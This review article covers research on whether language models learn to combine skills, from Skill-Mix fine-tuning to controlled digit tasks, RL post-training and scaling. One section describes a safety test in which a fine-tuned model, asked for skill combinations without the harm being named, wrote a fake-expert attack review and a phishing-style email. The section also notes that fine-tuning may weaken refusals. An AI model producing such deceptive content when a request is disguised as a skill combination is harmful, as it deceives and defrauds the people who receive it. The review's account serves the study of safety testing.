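Skill-Mix tests models without training them further. Zhao and colleagues asked whether examples can teach a small model to combine skills, and whether the model can then combine skills that the examples never combined. They fine-tuned two open models, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, by training them further on a small, specialised set of texts. Here k is again the number of skills requested.

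### What the examples contained

The team divided Skill-Mix's 101 skills by category because a random split would have put closely related skills in both the training and test sets. The 53 training skills are literary and rhetorical, such as metaphor and the straw man argument, though the published list also includes five biases categorized as reasoning. The 48 held-out skills come from logic, theory of mind, pragmatics, common sense and everyday physics. The team also reserved a random half of the 100 topics for testing.

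GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded them, and the team kept only those with full marks:

| Skills per text | Texts written | Texts kept | Skills used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,000 | 4,077 | all 101 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,277 | 53 training skills |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3,603 | 53 training skills |

The held-out skills therefore appear in the 13,957 texts, but only one at a time. Zhao and colleagues wanted the models to learn every skill in the test. The fine-tuning data included no text that GPT-4 wrote to show a held-out skill together with another skill.

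Some held-out skills must still have appeared, unlabeled, in the training combinations. For example, the loaded question is a training skill, but a loaded question such as "Why are you lying to me?" always contains a presupposition, which is a held-out skill. The fallacy of accident is also a training skill, and its standard example is a syllogism about surgeons and knives, though syllogisms are held out too.

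The tests on training skills also include many combinations not seen in training, because 53 skills form 23,426 groups of three and the 3,603 texts can cover at most 15 percent of them.

### Results on the held-out skills

The table shows the share of combinations of held-out skills, on held-out topics, that earned full marks from GPT-4 under Skill-Mix's stricter rule.

| Model | Fine-tuning texts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
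|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | none | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| | 1 skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| | 1 or 2 skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| | 1, 2 or 3 skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | none | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| | 1 skill | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| | 1 or 2 skills | 97% | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| | 1, 2 or 3 skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

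Training on the full set of texts raised LLaMA's score at k = 3 from 4 to 37 percent and Mistral's from 8 to 49 percent. Both models also improved at k = 4, although no training text was meant to show four skills. Scores at k = 5 stayed low.

These gains are large for so little text. The fine-tuned LLaMA model got full marks on 33 percent of combinations at k = 3 when tested on all 101 skills. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which is five times the size, did so on 1 percent in the original Skill-Mix.

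Oddly, the models did better on held-out skills than on training skills. At k = 3, LLaMA scored 37 percent on held-out skills and 24 percent on training skills. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training skills, which are literary and rhetorical, may be harder to combine. Several held-out skills, such as placing people and objects in space, are also hard to avoid when writing. When the team excluded skills common in ordinary text, Mistral's held-out score at k = 5 fell from 13 to 3 percent.

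### Knowing skills and combining them

A model might score better on combinations only because it has learned what each skill is. The rows for single-skill texts control for this. After training on those texts, LLaMA's score on one held-out skill rose from 46 to 87 percent, but its score at k = 3 rose only from 4 to 5 percent. Nearly all of its later gain at k = 3 came from training on texts that combine skills.

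The control is less conclusive for Mistral. The model was already fairly good at the single skills, yet training on single-skill texts raised its score at k = 3 from 8 to 20 percent, or 12 of the 41 points it eventually gained. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that Mistral was already better at combining skills, so learning to show each skill more clearly was enough to help. Even for LLaMA, single-skill texts account for 15 of the 50 points gained at k = 2.

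The control could have been stronger, because it used fewer than a third as many texts as the full training set. The team chose the number of training steps and the batch size by how well LLaMA did at k = 3 after training on the full set, then used the same settings everywhere. As a result, the control model went over its one-skill texts many more times, which may have made it worse at anything else. A set of 14,000 single-skill texts would have been a fairer comparison.

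Combining skills also remained harder than using them separately. If the three attempts were independent, and success on each skill in a text were independent of success on the others, LLaMA's 96 percent at k = 1 would imply about 63 percent at k = 3, but the actual figure is 37 percent.

### Do texts with more skills teach more?

Texts with three skills seemed especially useful, so the team checked whether this was just the effect of having more data. They drew 8,000 texts at random from the full set, about 2,000 of which show three skills, and compared them with the 10,354 texts that show one or two. These are LLaMA's scores on all 101 skills:

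| Fine-tuning texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,354 texts with 1 or 2 skills | 51% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| 8,000 texts with 1, 2 or 3 skills | 66% | 30% | 11% | 2% |
| 13,957 texts with 1, 2 or 3 skills | 65% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

The smaller set did better at every k. Both sets have roughly 16,000 demonstrations of skills, but a text with three skills contains three pairs, so the smaller set has about 9,800 examples of two skills together, compared with 6,300 in the larger one.

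This fits Arora and Goyal's prediction that more complex text teaches skills better. It is a more direct test than Velasco and Roque's because the number of skills per text actually changed. However, Arora and Goyal made their prediction for pretraining and for a fixed rate of mistakes in understanding, and nobody measured that rate here.

Sentence limits could be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. When a model is fine-tuned only on texts with one or two skills, none of the finished answers it trains on is longer than one sentence, but the tests with k = 4 allow three. The three-skill texts may have helped partly by training the model to write more than one sentence.

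### A second grader and other checks

GPT-4 wrote the examples, selected them and graded the results, so it might have given higher grades to texts that sounded like its own. Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus regrade LLaMA's texts for all 101 skills. In each cell, GPT-4's figure comes first and Claude's second.

| Fine-tuning texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% / 31% | 2% / 7% | 1% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
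| 1 skill | 27% / 45% | 5% / 14% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| 1, 2 or 3 skills | 65% / 69% | 33% / 57% | 15% / 26% | 6% / 10% |

With both graders, training on single-skill texts led to far less improvement than training on combined texts, or to none. This makes it unlikely that a bias in GPT-4's grading explains the result, although Claude might also give higher grades to prose in GPT-4's style.

The team trained each version of each model only once, because of the cost, and argues that the trend is consistent enough to trust. If each score is based on 100 combinations, as GPT-4's was in the original Skill-Mix, a score of 37 percent has a standard error of about five points. The rise from 4 to 37 percent is then far too large to be chance, but differences of a few points, including most of those at k = 5, could easily be.

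The models also failed the test for going beyond a "stochastic parrot" on held-out skills. To pass at k = 5 with common skills removed, a model has to score above an estimated 11 percent, assuming 2 trillion tokens of training data. To help the models, the team added about 1,000 texts with four skills to the fine-tuning data. LLaMA then scored 16 percent on training skills but 5 percent on held-out skills, and Mistral scored 23 percent and 2 percent.

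### A meta-skill, or the format of the test?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models acquired a "meta-skill", a general ability to combine skills, including skills outside the training combinations. A simpler explanation is that the models learned how to take this test. Every fine-tuning example used the same two requests as the test, first for a text and then for an improved version. The examples also showed how to arrange a reply, keep it short and avoid naming the skills.

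The single-skill control counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Single-skill texts taught LLaMA the same layout and habits, yet it hardly improved at k = 3, so it lacked something specific to texts with several skills.

That missing ability could still be fairly shallow. In one of the published samples, the fine-tuned LLaMA had to write about plumbers using four skills: the charge of hypocrisy known as *tu quoque*, a categorical syllogism, an aphorism and self-motivation. Skill-Mix gives the model an example of each skill, and the answer reuses three of them almost unchanged: a smoker who tells others not to smoke, the proverb "Pride goeth before a fall" and video games as a reward for finishing a job. The syllogism is new, but one of its two premises does no work. Zhao and colleagues present their samples as evidence that the model really combines skills rather than fooling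 the grader. This one looks more like four specimens in a row. (The original model had also borrowed the smoker, but stopped there.)

Other experiments show that format matters but probably doesn't explain everything. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* describes models that learned literary and rhetorical skills from separate examples, with none that combined the two. In one version, the researchers put random letters before the model's reasoning to stand in for an earlier step, which taught the model to continue from earlier reasoning. The full-mark rate for sentences that combine both kinds of skill rose from 17.6 to 22.9 percent for Llama 2-7B and from 42.0 to 49.0 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B. Further training on a small number of combinations raised the rates to 44.1 and 57.6 percent.

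Berthon and colleagues left their model's parameters unchanged and trained only a few artificial words for each new skill. The model could then combine two logical skills from Skill-Mix whose words had never been trained together, so it must already have had the ability to combine skills, at least for this pair. But training a skill alongside some partners doesn't always prepare a model to combine it with others. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), the median success rate with held-out partners was 0 percent.

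The most plausible reading, which lies between the two explanations, is that the models learned a technique for fitting several skills into a short text that works for many kinds of skills. A better test of a meta-skill would require models to produce a different kind of writing, without giving them an example of each skill to copy.

### Requests that don't name the harm

The closest thing to that test is in an appendix on AI safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that most safety tests use openly harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email. A user could instead ask for a combination of skills that would produce the same result.

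They tried this twice with the fine-tuned LLaMA. When asked for a product review that shows a false claim of expertise, an appeal to authority and jargon, the model wrote as an invented farming expert and attacked a grocer's produce. When asked for an email that shows three skills, it wrote as a famous sushi chef and urged readers to click a link. They report that the original model could not fulfil either request.

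Both requests include a skill from outside the list of 101, which is some evidence that the technique carries over to new skills. Two examples are very little evidence about safety, and the harm was not well hidden, since the definition of "email writing" in the second request practically describes a phishing message. It is unclear whether the original model lacked the ability or refused to help. Berthon and colleagues note that fine-tuning can introduce safety risks, so the new behaviour might come from weaker refusals rather than a better ability to combine skills.

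### Why the theory doesn't cover these results

Zhao and colleagues say their findings go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory for two reasons. The theory deals with skills that occur in the training passages, but their models improved at combining skills that were left out of the training combinations. They also say the theory assumes that a model can combine no more skills than a single training passage contains, but training on texts with up to three skills improved their models' performance with four. Strictly, the theory doesn't assume this limit, because Arora and Goyal define competence only for combinations no larger than a passage's own set of skills and make no claim about larger ones.

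The theory also does not account for this kind of fine-tuning. Fourteen thousand short texts are too few to matter in the scaling law, but fine-tuning on them multiplied LLaMA's score at k = 3 by nine.

In both of their reasons, Zhao and colleagues treat only the fine-tuning texts as training data, but LLaMA had already been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. If skills occur independently, the frequencies in *Skill-Mix* imply that a typical group of three uncommon skills would appear together up to 150,000 times in 1.2 trillion tokens, and a group of four about 2,000 times. Many of the combinations held out of fine-tuning had therefore probably appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning may have drawn out an ability the model already had.

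### Random pairs as general training data

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), again including Arora and Goyal, start from that view of fine-tuning in *Instruct-SkillMix*. They accept that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and try to teach the model to use that knowledge well in conversation. They had GPT-4-Turbo list the skills a chatbot needs, then write questions and answers that each involve a random pair of those skills.

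Four thousand such examples cost less than $600. After training on them, the basic version of LLaMA-3-8B scored 42.76 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.90 percent for Meta's own chat version. The benchmark measures how often a grader prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for length. More examples brought no further gain. The team cautions that the results "look stronger on paper than they actually are", because a model with a good average can still give bad answers too often.

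Pairing the skills contributed little. When the team trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples built around one skill each, it scored 38.34 percent, the same as with pairs. In an earlier version of the method, which took its skills from the Alpaca dataset, the scores were 27.04 percent for single skills and 27.48 percent for pairs. Training on the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca itself gave 10.09 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a strong model write questions around named skills. The single-skill examples may still have required several skills, since realistic questions usually do.

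Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, argue that random pairs of skills are often incoherent. Their method, STEPS, sorts skills into a tree by how often they occur together in real requests. It then picks combinations that are varied but come from related branches. This assumes that skills cluster, contrary to the Mixing Assumption.

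They report that scores on WildBench, a collection of difficult user requests, rose sharply when the training data included examples that combine skills. A model trained on 4,000 single-skill examples scored −22.75. Adding 500 examples with two skills raised this to 23.91, adding examples with six skills instead gave 27.19, and a mixture of all sizes gave 31.52.

This jump is hard to reconcile with Kaur and colleagues' finding that pairs barely help. The score of −22.75 is close to what LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B get without such training (−25.7 and −22.7), so training on single-skill examples seems to have had almost no effect. A language model made each combined example by merging existing examples of the separate skills. If the single-skill examples came straight from the existing collection, the jump may be due to better-written examples as much as to the number of skills.

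The comparison between the two methods is also doubtful. With 4,000 examples each, STEPS raised the base LLaMA-3-8B to 23.0 on WildBench and Instruct-SkillMix raised it to 19.7. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, Wei, Du and colleagues report a score of 0.47 percent for Instruct-SkillMix with this model, while Kaur and colleagues had reported 42.76 percent. The two papers must have trained or tested the model very differently.

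A comparison within STEPS is more convincing. Training raised the WildBench score of the chat version of LLaMA-3-8B from 34.2 to 36.3 when skills had to come from related branches, but lowered it to 29.3 when the team dropped that requirement. Training on examples that force unrelated skills together can therefore make a model that already follows instructions worse.

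## Later tests with controlled tasks

LLaMA's pretraining data may have included many of the combinations that Zhao and colleagues held out, and it is hard to check trillions of tokens for them. Later researchers therefore used artificial tasks, such as rearranging digits or swapping words, in which they could list every combination and choose which ones to include in training. These tasks are far simpler than prose, and most of the models are small, but researchers can change one condition at a time and see when a model can combine its skills.

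### Sets of skills and chains of skills

In *parallel* composition, neither skill depends on the other's result. A Skill-Mix text, for example, can show a metaphor in one clause and a syllogism in the next. In *sequential* composition, one skill works on the output of another, so the order can matter. Shifting the digits of 26647378 one place to the left, with the first digit moving to the end, and then swapping the digits in each adjacent pair gives 66747328, but swapping first gives 24637876.

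Arora and Goyal's skill graph doesn't record the order in which skills are used, so it would treat both digit tasks as the same combination. Their theorem still holds, because theta already includes any errors a model makes in chaining skills. But failure on sequential tasks limits what we can infer from the theorem. If such tasks are rare in ordinary text, a model can fail most of them and still have a low theta.

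The researchers also removed combinations on purpose, whereas in the theory a corpus lacks them by chance.

### How many combinations must training cover?

Leaving a modest share of skill combinations out of training does little harm. Berthon and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each. They trained it on single operations and on chains of two or three, but held out a quarter of the chains of three. On strings as long as those in training, the model was 1 to 6 percentage points less accurate on held-out chains than on familiar ones. On strings of new lengths, the gap was 11 to 16 points.

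Training on a much smaller share of the tasks can be enough if there are many tasks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) defined each task as a small mathematical function, built by adding together up to K of M weight matrices. An ordinary feedforward network, which is much simpler than a language model, received an input and a description of the chosen matrices and had to reproduce the function's output. The order of addition doesn't matter, so these tasks match the theory's unordered sets better than chains of digit operations do. In some experiments, the researchers held out up to 99.9 percent of the tasks. Networks did better on held-out tasks as the number of training tasks grew, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

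The total matters because it determines how many tasks 1 percent represents. Sixteen matrices can form 560 combinations of three, so 1 percent of them is five or six tasks. Thirty-two matrices can form 906,192 combinations of six, so 1 percent is about 9,000 tasks, and each matrix appears in roughly 1,700 of them.

The choice of training combinations also matters. Every matrix has to appear in some training task, and no group of matrices may appear only with one another. The second condition resembles the Mixing Assumption.

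*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27 to 95 percent when image models were tested on unseen combinations of visual concepts. Adding more images of combinations already in the training data did not fix this, but training on more kinds of combinations helped.

In principle, a learner could generalize from very few combinations of subtasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks made of T steps, each of which can be any of D subtasks, giving D^T tasks in all. Its main theorem shows that training on about D tasks, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to generalize to the rest. With ten choices at each of five steps, a modest multiple of ten training tasks would be enough to cover all 100,000. But the proof assumes that the data allow the learner to tell the subtasks apart, and it uses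 an idealized statistical procedure rather than ordinary network training.

Actual networks needed far more in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, whose random two-step functions a learner could master only by noticing which inputs were interchangeable. With 50 symbols, accuracy on unseen combinations jumped from failure to complete success at around 20,000 training examples, about a third of the 61,000 possible ones. The team also proved that with n symbols, a learner of this kind needs about n^c examples, where

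c = 2.5 − 0.5/r

and r is the number of times it must see two inputs behave alike before it treats them as interchangeable. The exponent therefore lies between 2 and 2.5, and the measured value was 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the possible inputs by eight but the required examples by only 4.8, so the share of inputs that training must cover falls by 40 percent.

Redhardt's and Chang's teams both found that the share of combinations a model must see in training shrinks as the number of possible combinations grows. Arora and Goyal's claim about novelty requires a similar pattern, because a corpus can contain only a tiny share of the possible groups of eight skills.

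### Skills learned together or apart

In the theory, every passage draws k skills at once, so a model practises each skill alongside others. *When Skills Fail to Compose*, from November 2026, describes what happens when new skills are never practised together. The researchers left the models' parameters unchanged and trained a separate block of 20 artificial words for each of six new digit skills, such as swapping neighbouring digits. They trained each new skill alongside operations the model already knew, but never alongside another new skill. To use a skill, they put its block in the prompt before the digits.

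The models performed nearly all the skills well alone. But when a prompt contained two blocks, average accuracy was between 0.9 and 6.4 percent on the four models tested, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. When the researchers instead had the model apply one skill, then apply the other to its written answer, accuracy rose to between 88 and 100 percent, so the models had both skills and lacked only the ability to use them together in a single step.

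By contrast, when a new skill was combined with an operation that had appeared in that skill's training, median accuracy was 100 percent in either order. The researchers therefore retrained the skills of two Qwen models alongside other learned blocks, then varied what each skill was paired with. The table gives the median accuracy on pairs.

| Partner of the retrained skill | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
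|---|---|---|
| The same block as in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| The same operation, in a block learned separately | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| An operation held out of training | 0% | 0% |

The middle row is the most surprising, because the pairs mostly failed even though each replacement block scored at least 90 percent alone and performed an operation that the skill had been trained with. Training had apparently fitted the skills to particular blocks rather than to the operations those blocks performed. Training directly on combined tasks didn't generalize well either. On one set of skills for the smallest model, it brought accuracy to 90.4 percent on the pairs used in training, but only to 10.4 percent on pairs that began with a held-out skill.

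Berthon and colleagues had more success with the same kind of artificial words. They taught their digit model two new skills: shifting the digits to the right, and replacing even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. Each time, they kept one familiar operation out of the training examples and then tested the new skill with it. They always used 100,000 examples but varied how many operations an example could contain. These are the average accuracies on chains that include the held-out operation:

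| Most operations per training example | Even/odd skill, chains of 2 | Even/odd skill, chains of 3 | Shift, chains of 2 | Shift, chains of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5% | 46% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 61% | 72% | 61% |
| 3 | 85% | 65% | 72% | 69% |

Practising a skill in combination with others helped the model combine it with skills it had not been paired with in training. Similarly, models learned more from Zhao and colleagues' texts with three skills than from their simpler ones. The held-out pairings were easier here because the model had already practised the other skill in many other chains, whereas in *When Skills Fail to Compose* the other skill was also a newly learned block.

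Berthon and colleagues also reported that the model could combine the two new skills although it had learned them independently. When the other researchers repeated this test, accuracy was 12.5 to 13.6 percent with the skills in one order and 44.0 to 89.8 percent in the other. Shifting digits and marking them as even or odd give the same answer in either order, so the task's difficulty can't explain the difference.

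These results don't contradict Arora and Goyal, since next-word prediction on ordinary text rarely teaches a skill alone. But they suggest that learning skills separately may not be enough for a model to combine them, so high scores on two isolated skills are poor evidence that it can.

### When one skill works on another's output

*When Skills Fail to Compose* also compares parallel and sequential combinations directly. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned six ways to edit a record containing a name and a total. In 18 of the 30 possible pairs, one edit changes the name and the other changes the total, so neither affects the other. Separately learned blocks failed even on these pairs, with average accuracy 97.8 points lower when both edits were in one request than when they were in two.

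The result was different when the prompt contained a procedure and two worked examples for each edit. The model then did about as well in one request as in two on 16 of the 18 independent pairs, but it still did clearly worse in one request on all six pairs in which the order of the edits changes the result. Written instructions therefore made parallel combination fairly easy, but sequential combination remained hard.

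Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested whether models could learn two skills, and how to combine them, entirely from examples in the prompt. They gave nine composite tasks to 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign after them means "swap them", so the correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor".

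Accuracy rose with more examples of the combined task but generally fell with more examples of the single skills. For Llama-13B, going from 2 to 30 examples of each skill lowered accuracy by 7.5 percent on average. The models often performed just one of the two skills, and adding examples of a skill made them more likely to perform only that one. Which examples they followed seemed to depend mainly on the symbols.

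Written intermediate steps helped only a little. With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combined task, average accuracy over the 12 models rose from 64 to 67 percent when the combined examples showed the intermediate result. It rose to 73 percent when the researchers also labelled every single-skill example with the step it belonged to. Part of the difficulty was working out when to apply each skill, which the digit experiments avoided by supplying the order.

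Writing out intermediate steps made a bigger difference to how much data a network needs. For a chain of three random functions, Chang and colleagues found that doubling the number of symbols multiplied the required training examples by about 6. When the network learned to write each intermediate result, the factor was 3.4, and it was about the same for a chain of five, since writing results down turns a long chain into a series of single steps.

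Networks still did not fully solve one kind of task, in which the same symbol affects both an early step and a later one. In these tasks, they treated the same intermediate result differently depending on that symbol. Even when they knew each function and had seen most of the possible inputs, they failed to master unseen combinations within the usual training time. Accuracy reached 96 percent only after extremely long training. Networks that wrote down their steps did better but remained imperfect.

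### Does reinforcement learning create new combinations?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new ways to combine its skills or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, the player can make 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They treated each operation as a skill, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on puzzles with three and four numbers, and then tested them on puzzles with more numbers. The table shows the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

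| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (trained) | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 (new) | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| 6 (new) | 41% | 45% | 45% |

A puzzle with six numbers needs five operations, while the training puzzles needed at most three. But one success in 32 attempts is an easy standard to meet. A model with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt would meet it on about 48 percent of puzzles.

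Solving longer puzzles might only require repeating familiar steps, so Park and colleagues also tested new structures of a familiar length. They removed the form A/B + C from training, along with its extensions to four numbers, such as A/(B + C) + D. The smallest model learned to solve these puzzles anyway, starting with the three-number form. Before reinforcement learning, it could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so it mainly learned when to use them.

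The structure of the expression also affected difficulty. When the last operation in a four-number puzzle was a division, the smallest model was right 88 percent of the time if it divided one pair by another, 77 percent if it divided a three-number expression by a single number, and 61 percent if it divided a single number by a three-number expression, as in A/(B − C/D). The team's explanation is that a model writing from left to right has to write the division sign before it has worked out the three-number expression. The largest model's figures were 91, 83 and 80 percent.

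The skill graph can't represent this difference. A/(B − C/D) and (A/B − C)/D use the same operations, two divisions and a subtraction, so they would count as the same combination.

Park and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. They examined proof steps that split a problem into two parts. The harder part came last in 35 percent of these steps in the examples the model had trained on before reinforcement learning, and in 29 percent in the finished model's own proofs of the same problems. This drop fits their explanation, although they compared the finished model with its training examples, not with an earlier version of the model.

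Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They trained a model that had already learned a set of functions for transforming strings of characters. Reinforcement learning enabled it to apply one function to the output of another in combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than those in training. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the single skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

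Other experiments found no such effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning helped them solve longer chains if their earlier training had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement if it had included only the separate skills. The paper describes this lack of improvement as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models often scored above 69 percent on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed when a problem required both.

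These results may be compatible. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that succeed, so it has nothing to strengthen if a model never combines two skills correctly by chance. A little earlier experience with combinations could make such successes possible, and a model pretrained on a broad range of text may already have some. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports on a model that had learned chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules and whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Because the original model did sometimes solve them, this result also fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on occasional successes.

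### The order of learning in pretraining

Arora and Goyal's theory concerns pretraining, where researchers can't choose every combination of skills but can track when a model learns particular tasks. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, saved at intervals during their first trillion tokens of training. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 were composite, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

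In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task reached a fixed level of accuracy no earlier than either of its two parts. In 19 cases it reached that level before one part, and in 3 cases before both. If the order were random, the composite would be last only a third of the time and first equally often. Models therefore tend to learn the parts first, but they don't always need to master each part separately before they can do the composite task.

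Models usually learn a composite task after its parts, but this order doesn't show that combining is a separate ability that they learn later. If two parts fail independently, the composite reaches 80 percent accuracy only once each part reaches about 89 percent, so it would come later even if combining the parts added no difficulty.

Liu, Sun and colleagues found better evidence of an extra difficulty when they tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change over training. They recorded each model's internal activity during every task and assumed that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. On average, their predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation in a held-out task's accuracy, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. The learning curves of composite tasks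 evidently share something that those of simple tasks lack.

The models never learned some combinations. The team had to leave out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed during training. Most of these were composites that involved writing a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on them throughout. These failures are compatible with the theorem, which exempts some combinations.

### Do larger models combine more?

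The doubling rule predicts how combinations grow when parameters and data grow together. None of these studies measured that growth directly, but several tested models of different sizes.

| Test | Smallest model | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separately learned digit skills in one prompt (Qwen2.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Countdown with six numbers (Qwen2.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion) | 41% | 45% | 45% |
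| Skills learned from examples in the prompt (Llama 2, 7, 13 and 70 billion) | 50% | 69% | 81% |

Larger models did no better on the digit skills, although the result for the 7-billion-parameter model includes one set of skills with a training failure. In Chang and colleagues' two-step tasks, model size also made little difference to how quickly the data requirement grew, with an exponent of 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that how much training such tasks need depends more on the data than on the model's capacity.

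The error rate of the Llama 2 models fell from 50 percent for the smallest to 19 percent for the largest, while excess entropy falls by only about 30 percent under the scaling law. Errors on a particular kind of combination can therefore fall much faster than excess entropy, or not at all. The two results don't refute the theory, which describes combinations in general, but they don't support a steady rate of doubling either.

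Redhardt and colleagues came closest to testing the theory, because they varied the size of the network, the number of components per task and the share of tasks held out. Given enough data, larger networks consistently did better on unseen combinations, even though they had more capacity to memorise the training tasks. They also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to M, the number of matrices, while memorising every combination would take exponentially more.

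Their results for larger combinations leave open how fast the number of skills a language model can combine would grow with scale. With a fixed share of tasks held out, networks generalized better when tasks had more components, whereas the doubling rule implies that larger combinations need larger models. But a fixed share of a larger family contains more training tasks, and a text corpus doesn't grow in this way when we consider larger groups of skills.
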